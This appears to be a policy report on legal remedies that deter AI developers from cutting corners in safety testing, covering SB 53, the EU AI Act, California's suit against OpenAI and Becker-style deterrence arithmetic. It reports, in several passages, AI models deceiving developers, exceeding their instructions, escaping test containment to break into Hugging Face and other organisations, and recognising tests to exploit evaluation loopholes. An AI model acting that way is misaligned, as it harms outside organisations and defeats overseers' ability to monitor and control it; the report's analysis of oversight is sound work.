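# Remedies that deter AI developers from cutting corners in safety evaluation

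## What does it mean to cut corners in a safety evaluation?

A safety evaluation is a structured test of whether an AI model has dangerous abilities or tendencies, or whether its safeguards work. Testers may ask a model for help making a pathogen, see whether it can break into a practice computer network, or try to persuade it to answer requests it has refused. The tests matter most at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies do much of the testing themselves, shortly before they hope to sell the models. A bad result can stop a launch, which gives companies a reason to skip tests. Regulators who want honest testing therefore have to decide what should happen to a developer that tests less than it should.

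No single test can show how safe a model is. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls evaluations the best tool available but stresses that each kind measures something different. A capability test measures what a model can do at its best, while a safeguard test measures what a user can get out of it with the protections switched on. A model may pass the safeguard test and still have dangerous knowledge, which matters if someone later finds a way around the protections.

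### From test result to release decision

Most leading Western developers have published a safety framework, which sets out what the company will test, what results count as dangerous and what it will then do. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Anthropic (2026) describes the core of that policy as an if-then commitment, meaning that if a model passed a set level of capability in an area such as biology, the company had to add stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) uses a fuller version as its ideal, in which every danger threshold has a matching safeguard threshold, and a company that cannot reach the required safeguards stops developing or deploying the model until it can.

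Developers often respond to a worrying test result by releasing the model with extra safeguards. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies did this with new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices build biological weapons. Sometimes the developer holds the model back. In September 2026, OpenAI scrapped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a flagship product. Its head of safety systems said the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond its instructions without checking back, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*.

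A system card, which Google calls a "model card", is the report a developer publishes with a model, including its safety test results. Outsiders can check whether a company kept its word by comparing the card with the framework the company wrote in advance.

That comparison only works if the framework commits the company to something definite, and most frameworks commit it to little. Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the non-profit SaferAI, scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, so companies could score higher than they do. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used phrases like "may consider" for their hardest decisions.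 A company that says only that it may consider a pause can carry on without breaking its commitment. The scores cover only what the documents say, and a company may behave better or worse than its documents suggest.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers conduct as well, though it still relies mainly on what companies disclose. Its seven outside reviewers graded nine developers in July 2026 and gave none more than a C+. Five had published frameworks, but DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral had not.

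### The ways to cut corners

The simplest shortcut is to skip a test. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found no data in xAI's assessments on whether its models can carry out AI research, an ability for which Anthropic sets a threshold. They also found that no company had run human uplift trials on the flagship models they examined. These trials measure how much better people do at a dangerous task with the model than without it. They are slow and expensive, which probably explains their absence better than bad faith does.

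Outsiders, however, cannot tell a skipped test from an unpublished one. When xAI released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a system card, it claimed to have evaluated the model internally but gave no details, Fortune (2025) reported. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) summarises a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis. Of 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026, only 31 had a published safety result that the researchers could match to the model, and only nine had one by launch. The companies may have tested the others privately. In a dispute that is still unresolved, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accuses OpenAI of omitting a loss-of-control assessment that its own framework promises, while OpenAI says it is "confident" that it complies with California law, according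 to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*.

A developer can also run the test but shorten it. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* relays a Financial Times report that testers had six months with OpenAI's GPT-4 but only days with its later model o3. People involved described the testing as less thorough and short of resources. A year later, outside testers described similar problems in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). They said that some now get days instead of weeks, and that testers often share one connection to the model and hit its usage cap before they can finish a large test.

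A less visible way to cut corners is to run a test to its full length but make little effort to draw out what the model can do. Evaluators call that effort elicitation. It includes switching off the model's trained refusals and giving it suitable tools. Without it, a low score on a weapons test may only mean that the model declined to answer, and a user who gets past the refusals will have access to the ability that the test missed. OpenAI accordingly gave outside testers in cybersecurity and biosafety versions of its models both with and without safety measures. A reviewer for the Future of Life Institute judged xAI's elicitation weak. That is an expert's opinion of the quality of the work and does not establish whether xAI held back on purpose.

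Training a model on the test is like giving a pupil the exam paper in advance. So far, there is only suspicion that developers do this. Amin Karbasi, chief AI scientist at Cisco, told Axios that if every model scores 95% on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions), the companies could be training on it. The temptation is to train on tests of refusals or honesty, because practice makes the model look safer than it is. Practice on hacking problems makes it look more dangerous than it is, which no developer wants.

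Selective reporting means running the tests properly but omitting or softening some of the results. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely reveals the exact test conditions or "whether negative findings were softened or withheld", which makes proven cases hard to find. Partial disclosure is easier to document. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, an analysis from the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that developers should publish results from before and after they add safeguards, because the "after" results alone don't show how much depends on the safeguards. It credits OpenAI with publishing both for its o1 model. For Deep Research, a tool built on o3, OpenAI had at the time of the analysis announced a "medium" risk rating and promised to publish the supporting results later.

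A developer can change a safety threshold when a result comes too close to it. Anthropic's revision of its policy in February 2026 is the best-documented example, though a contested one. According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the old policy required the company to present a positive case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level once a model could do the whole job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. The new policy drops that threshold and keeps a higher one, a model able to compress two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic also gave up its commitment to pause if its safeguards fell short.

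Anthropic defended the change by arguing that a company that pauses alone merely hands the lead to less careful rivals. It also conceded that the old policy had given it a reason not to declare a threshold reached, because doing so would have triggered very costly measures. Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first and then warmed to it: the company kept its existing safeguards, promised regular risk reports, and in their view did better to admit its limits than to leave in place a promise it would not honour. They also note that the old commitment had an escape clause. A reviewer for the Future of Life Institute was harsher, writing that the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Anthropic did at least change its thresholds publicly, and the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists five versions between February and July. But it did so after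 some models had, by its own account, clearly approached existing thresholds, which is when a change of threshold deserves the most suspicion.

Some corner-cutting makes the test itself dangerous. In July 2026, during internal testing and before any release, OpenAI models got around limits on their internet access and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) traces this and similar incidents to weaknesses in developers' monitoring and containment, the barriers meant to isolate a model from the outside world during testing.

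Finally, a developer can release a model before the review is finished. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 without a model card, despite earlier voluntary promises. It told Fortune (2025) on April 2 that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming", but a week later there was still no card. This shows only that Google reported late, not that it tested late. OpenAI's internal use of its models is a clearer example, since it told the Future of Life Institute that outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". After the Hugging Face breach, internal use can hardly be considered harmless.

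### Evasion, carelessness and honest error

Suppose three developers publish the same reassuringly low score on a test of biological skill, and their models pose the same danger to the public. At the first, managers saw a high score, reran the test with a weaker set-up and published the second score. At the second, an engineer forgot to switch off the model's refusals and nobody checked. The third carefully ran the best test available, but it failed to detect the model's skill.

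The law has good reason to treat the three differently. The managers made a choice that a large enough and likely enough penalty might have changed. A penalty may also make the careless team check its work, though training or a mandatory checklist might do so more cheaply. No penalty could have made the third team find something that the available science could not detect. Punishing that team risks overdeterrence, in which fear of a mistaken penalty discourages useful and lawful conduct. A developer might run fewer tests, or publish less about those it runs.

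Honest error is common because the science is young. The UK AI Security Institute considers it too young for independent evaluations to certify a system as safe. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025) found that even the alternatives to benchmarks, such as case-by-case audits, fall far short of systematic assessment. Anthropic describes a "zone of ambiguity" around biological risk. Its models pass most of the quick capability tests, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but those tests cannot show that the risk is high either. Longer laboratory studies might help, but more powerful models arrive before the studies end.

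A safety evaluation can produce a misleading result without anyone being at fault. Test scenarios tend to contain small signs that they are artificial, and a capable model may detect them and behave better than it would with real users. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, told Axios that testers must now guess how a model that knows it is being watched would act elsewhere. But a company that finds signs of such awareness in its own records and publishes the favourable score without mentioning them is careless at best.

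Documented cases seldom fit into one category. The Hugging Face breach looks like carelessness, since stronger barriers might have prevented it, but Chan also warns that it is hard to build a secure box around something much smarter than its builders. Deciding which category a case belongs to requires evidence of what staff knew and when, which system cards rarely contain.

### Why speed pays

Even a well-meaning developer loses customers, and perhaps its lead, with every week of testing, while much of the harm from a missed danger would fall on other people, later, if it came at all. Sources in the o3 case attributed the short testing time to OpenAI's wish to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. An Anthropic executive gave a similar reason for ending the pause commitment, saying that unilateral promises made little sense with competitors "blazing ahead", Semafor reported. Each company can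 truthfully cite competition from the others. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers saw the result in the companies' frameworks, several of which now let a company relax its own rules if rivals do not follow similar ones.

Voluntary promises could not correct this, because developers who broke them faced little more than bad press. Google's missing model card drew critical coverage, but regulators could not fine the company for breaking a voluntary promise. Bengio and colleagues found in February 2026 that most risk management in the industry was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were starting to turn parts of it into law.

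The law can discourage cutting corners through remedies, meaning any legal consequences of breaking a procedure, and there are four main candidates. A fine takes money from the company after a breach. Exclusion of evaluation evidence means a regulator refuses to count test results in a developer's favour if a flawed or dishonest procedure produced them, much as American criminal courts generally refuse evidence from an unconstitutional police search. Personal liability penalises the executives or staff responsible. A deployment halt stops, restricts or reverses the release or use of the model.

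## What penalties do AI developers face today, and have any been imposed?

Lawmakers have so far relied mainly on fines. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that let authorities fine developers that neglect their safety duties. Enforcement has only just begun. By early December 2026, California had sued OpenAI, and the European Commission was reportedly preparing formal cases against OpenAI and Anthropic, but none of these actions had led to a fine.

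### California holds developers to their own promises

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect at the start of 2026. It covers frontier models, which the State of California's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish and follow a safety framework that covers ten subjects, including how they set and test danger thresholds, use outside assessors, and manage the risks of models that only their own staff use.

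A large developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement by the day it releases a new frontier model. It can do this in a system card. It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. It must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

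A large developer owes up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to publish a required document, misleads the public about its risks or its compliance, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the money. The act does not explain how to count violations, so a company that skips four promised tests on one model may have committed one violation or four.

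These rules cover some kinds of corner-cutting better than others. Skipping a test promised in the framework is a clear violation, and softening a bad result may count as a misleading statement. A company that makes little effort to draw out a model's abilities during a test violates the rules only if it promised that effort in its framework or misdescribed what it did. The act has an exception for false statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, but not for breaking the framework. A court could still penalize an honest mistake lightly, because the size of the penalty depends on the severity of the violation.

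New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The state legislature originally passed maximums of $10 million and $30 million, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated them down before signing. Even at the lower amounts, the higher fine for repeat violations makes some sense, since a developer that releases several models a year would pay more if it kept breaking the law. Illinois's SB 315 also carries civil penalties and requires outside audits.

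### Europe's fines rise with turnover

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce the risk of large-scale harm and report serious incidents. The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Act's penalty clause, the European Commission's *Article 101*, caps fines at 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

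The Commission can fine a developer only for an intentional or negligent breach. Of the three hypothetical developers described earlier, it could fine the one whose managers reran a test to get a lower score and the one whose engineer forgot to switch off the model's refusals. It probably could not fine the one that carefully ran the best available test.

Developers can also be fined for obstruction. The breaches listed in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* include ignoring a request for information, supplying misleading answers and denying the Commission access to a model. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), officials may demand access to everything the developer's own employees can use, including the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). They may also order the developer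 to stop logging the officials' activity, which makes it harder for a company to study the official tests and train its next model to pass them.

The same regulation gives a developer at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings before any fine. If the matter is urgent, the Commission can order temporary measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens a case.

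### Two other ways to set the price

California's legislature had earlier passed a tougher bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. Its largest penalties would have been up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and up to 30% for later ones. A company that has spent more on a model has more to lose from delaying it, so the penalty would have grown with the incentive to cut corners. But these penalties would have applied only if the violation caused harm or created an imminent threat to public safety, so a developer that skipped a test without either result would have escaped them. SB 53 penalises a developer for breaking its promises even if nobody gets hurt.

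SB 1047 would also have placed more requirements on developers and the state. According to the California Legislature's summary, an early draft would have created a Frontier Model Division to receive incident reports. Newsom objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost rather than how dangerously people used them.

A bill proposed by US Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner in September 2026 would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department and allow fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026). A daily fine suits a breach that the company can end at any time, such as a missing safety report. It fits less well when a developer has released a model after three days of testing, because that breach has no clear end date.

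The table compares the maximum penalties for an imaginary developer with $20 billion in annual revenue and a model that cost $1 billion in computing power to train. The developer commits only one violation, its first, which lasts 30 days and causes some harm. The example assumes that one euro equals one dollar.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Maximum penalty | Ceiling in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
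| California SB 53 | In force | $1 million per violation | $1 million |
| New York RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million |
| EU AI Act | Enforceable since August 2026 | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | €600 million |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | 10% of computing cost, then 30% | $100 million |
| Schatz and Warner bill | Introduced in September 2026 | $250,000 per violation per day | $7.5 million |

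These are maximums, and the authorities may ask for far less. The imaginary company takes in $1 million roughly every 26 minutes, and the European maximum is the only one now in force that would be large enough to notice in its annual accounts.

### A rule that the developer can rewrite

SB 53 penalizes a company for breaking its framework but lets the company decide most of what the framework says. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune that "it's totally up to them to choose what the rules are". A developer can also change its rules. It must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days, but no official has to approve the change, and the act sets no standard for the justification.

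Companies have a reason to promise less because they can be penalized for breaking a commitment but not for making a weak one. A company that firmly commits to pause at a certain test result now risks a fine if it carries on, which gives its lawyers a reason to keep the "may consider" wording that Stelling and colleagues found in many frameworks. In February 2026, Anthropic decided to drop its commitment to pause, the kind of change the act would let a developer make if it explained why.

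A company can rewrite its framework, but the new version must still address all ten subjects. A change made after a violation should not undo the violation, since the earlier version applied at the time. A company that loosens a threshold just before a launch must also do so publicly, so employees, customers and journalists can ask why.

Supporters of this approach can point out that the science of testing is young. A legislature that wrote particular tests into law would probably have to replace them within a year or two. Publication lets outsiders see what companies do and gives lawmakers better evidence for stricter rules later. California's legislature reasoned similarly. It found that the major developers had already adopted frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough, and concluded that reporting had to be compulsory.

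The law also makes some formerly voluntary promises enforceable. In 2025, Google faced only bad press over a missing model card. Today, a large developer that releases a frontier model in California without the required summaries could owe up to $1 million. SB 53 also protects employees who report violations to the attorney general, if their job is to assess or manage critical safety risks. These employees are often the only people who know that a test never took place.

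But publishing a company's promises does little unless someone compares them with what the company did and the attorney general is willing to act on the difference. A case against OpenAI shows that even the comparison can be hard.

### The missing risk tiers

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to meet SB 53's requirements. In it, the company promised to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Forlini reports that OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without assigning any tiers. The Midas Project alleges at least three violations of the law.

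In reply, OpenAI told Fortune that its older Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to serious risks, while the newer one explains how its practices line up with regulation. OpenAI did assess the models under the older framework, and it rated Astra "critical", the highest level, for its hacking abilities. It can therefore argue that it did the important work and only reported it under different headings.

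That argument is reasonable for hacking, where the public learned from the rating roughly what it would have learned from a tier. It is weaker for loss of control because, according to the Midas Project, the older framework contains no assessment of that danger. Accepting the argument also leaves OpenAI with two frameworks and lets it dispute which one it must follow. If a company can answer a complaint about one document by citing another, its duty to follow its own framework is much weaker.

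The penalty would be small, at most $3 million for three violations by OpenAI, or $12 million if a court treated each of the twelve missing tiers as a separate violation. A ruling on which document counts would probably matter more to the industry than either sum, but only the attorney general can ask a court for a penalty under the act.

### California v. OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over how it had contained and monitored its models during testing. The case centres on the July breach of Hugging Face. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment with their usual protections removed, and that it ignored or missed signs over several weeks that they had escaped. Bonta blames a culture that puts rapid growth ahead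 of safety. OpenAI has said that it learned of the breach only when Hugging Face told it. No court has ruled on the allegations yet.

The suit rests on two older bodies of law. California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, while public nuisance law protects rights that a whole community shares, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Bonta can use the first to challenge differences between what OpenAI told the public and what it did. For instance, he alleges that the company never set up the continuous monitoring called for in its Preparedness Framework, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). For the nuisance claim, which does not depend on any promise, Bonta argues that unsafe experiments endanger everyone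 whose computers are connected to the internet.

The July incident fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules, according to a Politico finding reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). This is partly because the act treats a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer can also qualify, but only if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke deception and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A break-in that injures nobody can therefore go unreported even if it exposes serious failings in a developer's testing.

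In August, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to close part of this gap by extending the law to models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor those models for conduct that could break through another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. This would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face, but not a skipped test or a badly contained model that did not escape. The change does not appear to have become law. The penalty section, *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2025), as published in 2026, still lists only the original 2025 enactment.

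Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger. He also wants OpenAI to return money or property it wrongly obtained, give up any profits from the violations, and pay civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000.

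The court could also reach a far larger sum by counting violations differently. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson under the same law and a related one on false advertising, based largely on counting each misleading brochure or similar communication as a violation. Many people read OpenAI's assurances about its testing, so the claim that it misled the public may lead to larger penalties than the escapes. Profits will be harder to calculate, because the agents in the July attack ran on experimental models that OpenAI was not selling.

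The number of incidents is uncertain. Bonta writes in the complaint that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents "over 80 times" during testing, while his press release says "at least 80". Xinhua reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 of them. Mills (2026), in *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents*, describes all of them as undisclosed, but given those 27, more than 50 undisclosed incidents seems closer. The total is also a poor guide to how serious the incidents were. Bonta accuses OpenAI of refusing to provide details of them all and of answering his subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and a few dozen redacted messages.

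On the day of the suit, OpenAI announced that four independent evaluators would monitor its systems during testing before release. The timing suggests that OpenAI wanted something to show that day, but the agreement probably took longer than a day to arrange. OpenAI had already promised in August to isolate its test environments better, tighten limits on internet access and increase monitoring. It had also paused training of its most capable models on 25 September, before Bonta served his subpoena, and resumed on 1 October. Hugging Face's discovery, the public embarrassment and the state's investigation may all have contributed to these changes, so the changes are weak evidence that the threat of penalties works.

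The US Federal Trade Commission also demanded documents on safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic in October, according to an Axios report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). A legal non-profit has sued OpenAI under California's computer-crime law, and the company calls the case completely without merit.

### The Commission's inquiries

The European Commission began more broadly, sending information requests about safety, security and copyright to more than 30 AI companies on 1 September, Mills reports. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, later said the safety questions covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

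The Commission then sought more information from OpenAI and Anthropic about the Hugging Face breach and a separate case in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which cites Euronews. In November the Office sent further questions about how many incidents had taken place, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

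Whether the Commission can punish what happened is disputed. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He doubts that a company has put an agent into service when the agent escapes from a test.

A Commission official, speaking anonymously to Euronews, interpreted the exemption more narrowly. The official said the Commission will not police testing itself, but the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the European market. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the breach affected customers in the EU. Bot Mutiny reports that the Commission compares the escape to a virus getting out of a laboratory.

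Scannell's reading is closer to the ordinary meaning of the words, because a company that places a product on the market normally does so on purpose. The Commission's reading fits the Act's purpose better, since the exemption makes most sense for tests that stay inside the laboratory. But the Commission's reading would make a developer's liability depend partly on luck. Two companies could use equally weak barriers, and only the one whose model got out and reached Europe would face a fine.

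The Commission may be able to act without settling the dispute. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk properly during internal research. The Commission can separately penalize a company for misleading or incomplete answers to its questions, although the company could argue that questions about exempt activity were unlawful.

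The Future Society and other campaign groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament, have urged EU leaders to follow the Commission's information requests with official evaluations and, if necessary, fines and the removal of models from the market. They also point out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to build the capacity to check those claims.

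Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission could open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission must issue preliminary findings and then give a company at least 21 days to respond before fining it, so a European fine is unlikely before 2027 even if a case opens in December.

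## When does the threat of a penalty change what a company does?

No AI developer has yet paid a fine under the new safety laws, so nobody can observe how such fines affect testing. The next best approach is to work out in theory when a penalty should deter a company, then check whether companies in other industries behave that way.

The standard theory comes from the economist Gary Becker. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968) assumes that people break the law when they expect to gain more from it than from spending their time and money on something else. On this view, offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else but face different costs and benefits. The assumption is doubtful for someone who throws a punch in a bar, but more plausible for a company, which employs people to compare costs and benefits.

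### The arithmetic of a breach

Suppose a breach is worth G to a company. If it commits the breach, it has a chance p of receiving a sanction that costs it S. On average, the company can expect to lose p times S, so the threat deters the breach when:

pS > G

A shortcut worth $10 million stops being a good bet once the company thinks taking it carries more than a 20% chance of losing $50 million.

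This formula assumes that the company keeps its gain and pays the penalty out of it. Some remedies take the gain away as well. The company then has a chance p of losing S and gaining nothing, and a chance 1 − p of keeping G. Its expected return is (1 − p)G − pS, which falls below zero when:

p > G/(G + S)

If a remedy only takes back the gain, S is zero and the right-hand side equals 1. The company then risks nothing by cutting corners, because at worst it ends up where it started. The remedy therefore needs to add a penalty, such as a delay or the expense of repeating the tests.

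Becker's own version accounts for attitudes to risk. He wrote the value of an offence as pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y), where Y is the gain, f is the punishment expressed in money, and U converts money into how much the offender cares about it. For an offender who values every dollar equally, this reduces to Y − pf, which gives the first formula above.

### An invented example

All figures in this example and the table are invented. A developer with an annual turnover of $30 billion can launch a model four weeks early by cutting its safety tests short, and the early launch is worth $100 million to it. The table shows how likely each remedy would have to be for the developer's expected loss to exceed that gain.

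| Remedy | Cost to the developer | Chance needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| One fine of $1 million | $1 million | No chance is high enough |
| Fine of 3% of turnover | $900 million | About 11% |
| Withdrawal of the model | $600 million | About 17% |
| Rejection of the test results | The $100 million gain, plus $200 million | About 33% |

The $1 million fine wouldn't deter the developer even if it were certain to pay, because it would still come out $99 million ahead. The order of the other three depends on the amounts chosen. Withdrawing a flagship product might cost several billion dollars, in which case a few percent chance of having to withdraw it would be enough to deter the developer.

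The table also leaves out how likely each remedy is in practice. To deter a company, rejection of its test results has to be three times as likely as the large fine. But a regulator that examines every set of results before launch might well spot the required third of flawed ones, whereas an authority that has to discover a breach afterwards and prove it might not reach the one in nine required for the fine.

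The first row would change if the developer had committed many violations, and California's SB 53 leaves courts to decide how to count them. At a maximum of $1 million per violation, the total fine would exceed the gain only if a court counted more than 100. With just over 100, the fine would deter the developer only if it were nearly certain to pay. With 1,000, the maximum would be $1 billion, and a greater than 10% chance of having to pay it would be enough to deter. The California fine could therefore be too small to deter or about as strong as the European one, depending on how courts count violations.

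The state's older Unfair Competition Law sets a penalty of $2,500 per violation, so it would take 40,000 violations to match the gain. A court might reach that number by counting misleading messages to customers, but it would be unlikely to reach it by counting tests.

### Why the threat can be weaker than the law suggests

A developer is penalized only if someone notices the breach, an authority brings a case, and the case succeeds. The chance of a penalty is therefore the chances of these three steps multiplied together. If they were 30%, 50% and 60%, the developer would face a 9% chance of paying. The $900 million fine needs a chance of about 11% to deter the developer, so it would narrowly fail, even though each step seems reasonably likely. Noticing the breach is often the hardest step, since much of the evidence stays inside the company.

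Delay weakens the threat further. A company that discounts future money at 15% a year would treat a $900 million fine due in three years as a cost of about $592 million today. The chance of a fine would then have to be 17%, rather than 11%, to deter it. By the time the fine is due, the executives who approved the shortcut may also have left, and the model may be obsolete.

A fine cannot take more than a company has. Suppose a start-up with $50 million in the bank gains the same $100 million from launching early. It can lose at most $150 million, so deterring it would take about a 67% chance of a fine that large. A start-up that will go bankrupt unless it launches soon has even less to lose. Fines are therefore least likely to deter some of the companies most tempted to rush.

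Insurance can have a similar effect where the law allows it to cover penalties. If an insurer paid 90% of the $900 million fine, the developer would bear $90 million, less than it gained. But an insurer that expected to pay might insist on proper testing before it sold the policy, or charge careless developers more. Those terms would give the developer a reason to test properly, but only if the insurer could tell good testing from bad.

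Finally, the formula treats a company as one person. Suppose the head of product earns a bonus for launching on time, while any fine comes out of the company's profits two years later. That manager gains the bonus by cutting the tests short and may lose almost nothing from the fine. The board could fix this by making bonuses depend on following safety procedures, but it would have to know what happened in the tests. Personal liability is another way to make the penalty fall on the people who decide.

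### Certainty or severity?

A government can strengthen the threat of a penalty by making the penalty more likely or larger. In the simple formula, deterrence depends only on the penalty's probability multiplied by its size, so a 10% chance of losing $1 billion deters as much as a 50% chance of losing $200 million. Increasing the size seems cheaper, because making a penalty more likely means paying more investigators, while writing a larger number into a statute costs nothing.

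Becker extended this reasoning to conclude that if offenders care only about the average outcome, the cheapest policy is to catch very few of them and punish those few enormously. He noted that English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries tended to combine harsh punishments with a low chance of conviction. But he also noted that judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment seems excessive. Another objection is that companies can pay only so much.

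Attitudes to risk complicate the choice. Becker showed that people who enjoy risk respond more to a rise in the probability of punishment than to an equal percentage rise in its size, while people who dislike risk respond more to the rise in size. Experienced judges commonly believe that certainty deters more than severity. If they are right, Becker reasoned, offenders must on balance like risk, and he cited studies of seven serious crimes in the United States that suggested this.

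It is unclear whether AI developers respond more to the size of a penalty or to the chance of being punished. A large, diversified company has reason to fear a penalty that would threaten its other businesses. A laboratory whose founders believe the winner of the race will take everything may be more willing to gamble, in which case raising the chance of punishment would deter it more than raising the penalty.

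The evidence on regulated businesses does not settle when the threat of a penalty changes what a company does. *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment* (Friesen, 2009) found in laboratory experiments on compliance that raising the penalty deterred people more than an equivalent rise in its probability. *Environmental Management Responses to Punishment* (Friesen and Earnhart, 2012) found that regulated facilities responded equally to the size and the likelihood of fines, and that corporate culture mattered too. Earnhart and Friesen (2023), who later studied wastewater from chemical plants, call the evidence mixed.

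Lawmakers should therefore be wary of the claim that the certainty of a penalty always matters more than its size, which may be true for burglars but not for companies. The arithmetic is clearer at the extremes. If a fine is smaller than what a company gains by cutting corners, adding investigators won't make it a deterrent, and a huge fine does little if companies are sure that nobody will ever impose it.

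### Penalising careful companies

Authorities sometimes penalize innocent companies by mistake, a possibility left out of the calculation so far. AI evaluation is a young science, so authorities may struggle to tell a careless test from a careful one that missed something.

Mistakes of this kind weaken deterrence as well as being unfair. Let q be the chance that a developer pays the penalty even though it followed the procedure. By cutting corners, it raises its chance of paying from q to p, so the extra risk is only the difference between them. The condition for deterrence becomes:

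(p − q)S > G

If a developer that cuts corners has a 15% chance of paying the $900 million fine, and careful developers are never fined, the expected cost of $135 million exceeds the $100 million the shortcut is worth. But if a careful developer has a 5% chance of paying too, cutting corners adds only 10 percentage points of risk, or $90 million in expected cost, and the shortcut is profitable again.

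Raising the fine above $1 billion would restore deterrence in theory, but it would also raise the careful developer's expected loss above $50 million, even though it complied with the law. A larger fine can therefore lead to overdeterrence. The developer might test and publish less, and might also keep a useful model out of the country.

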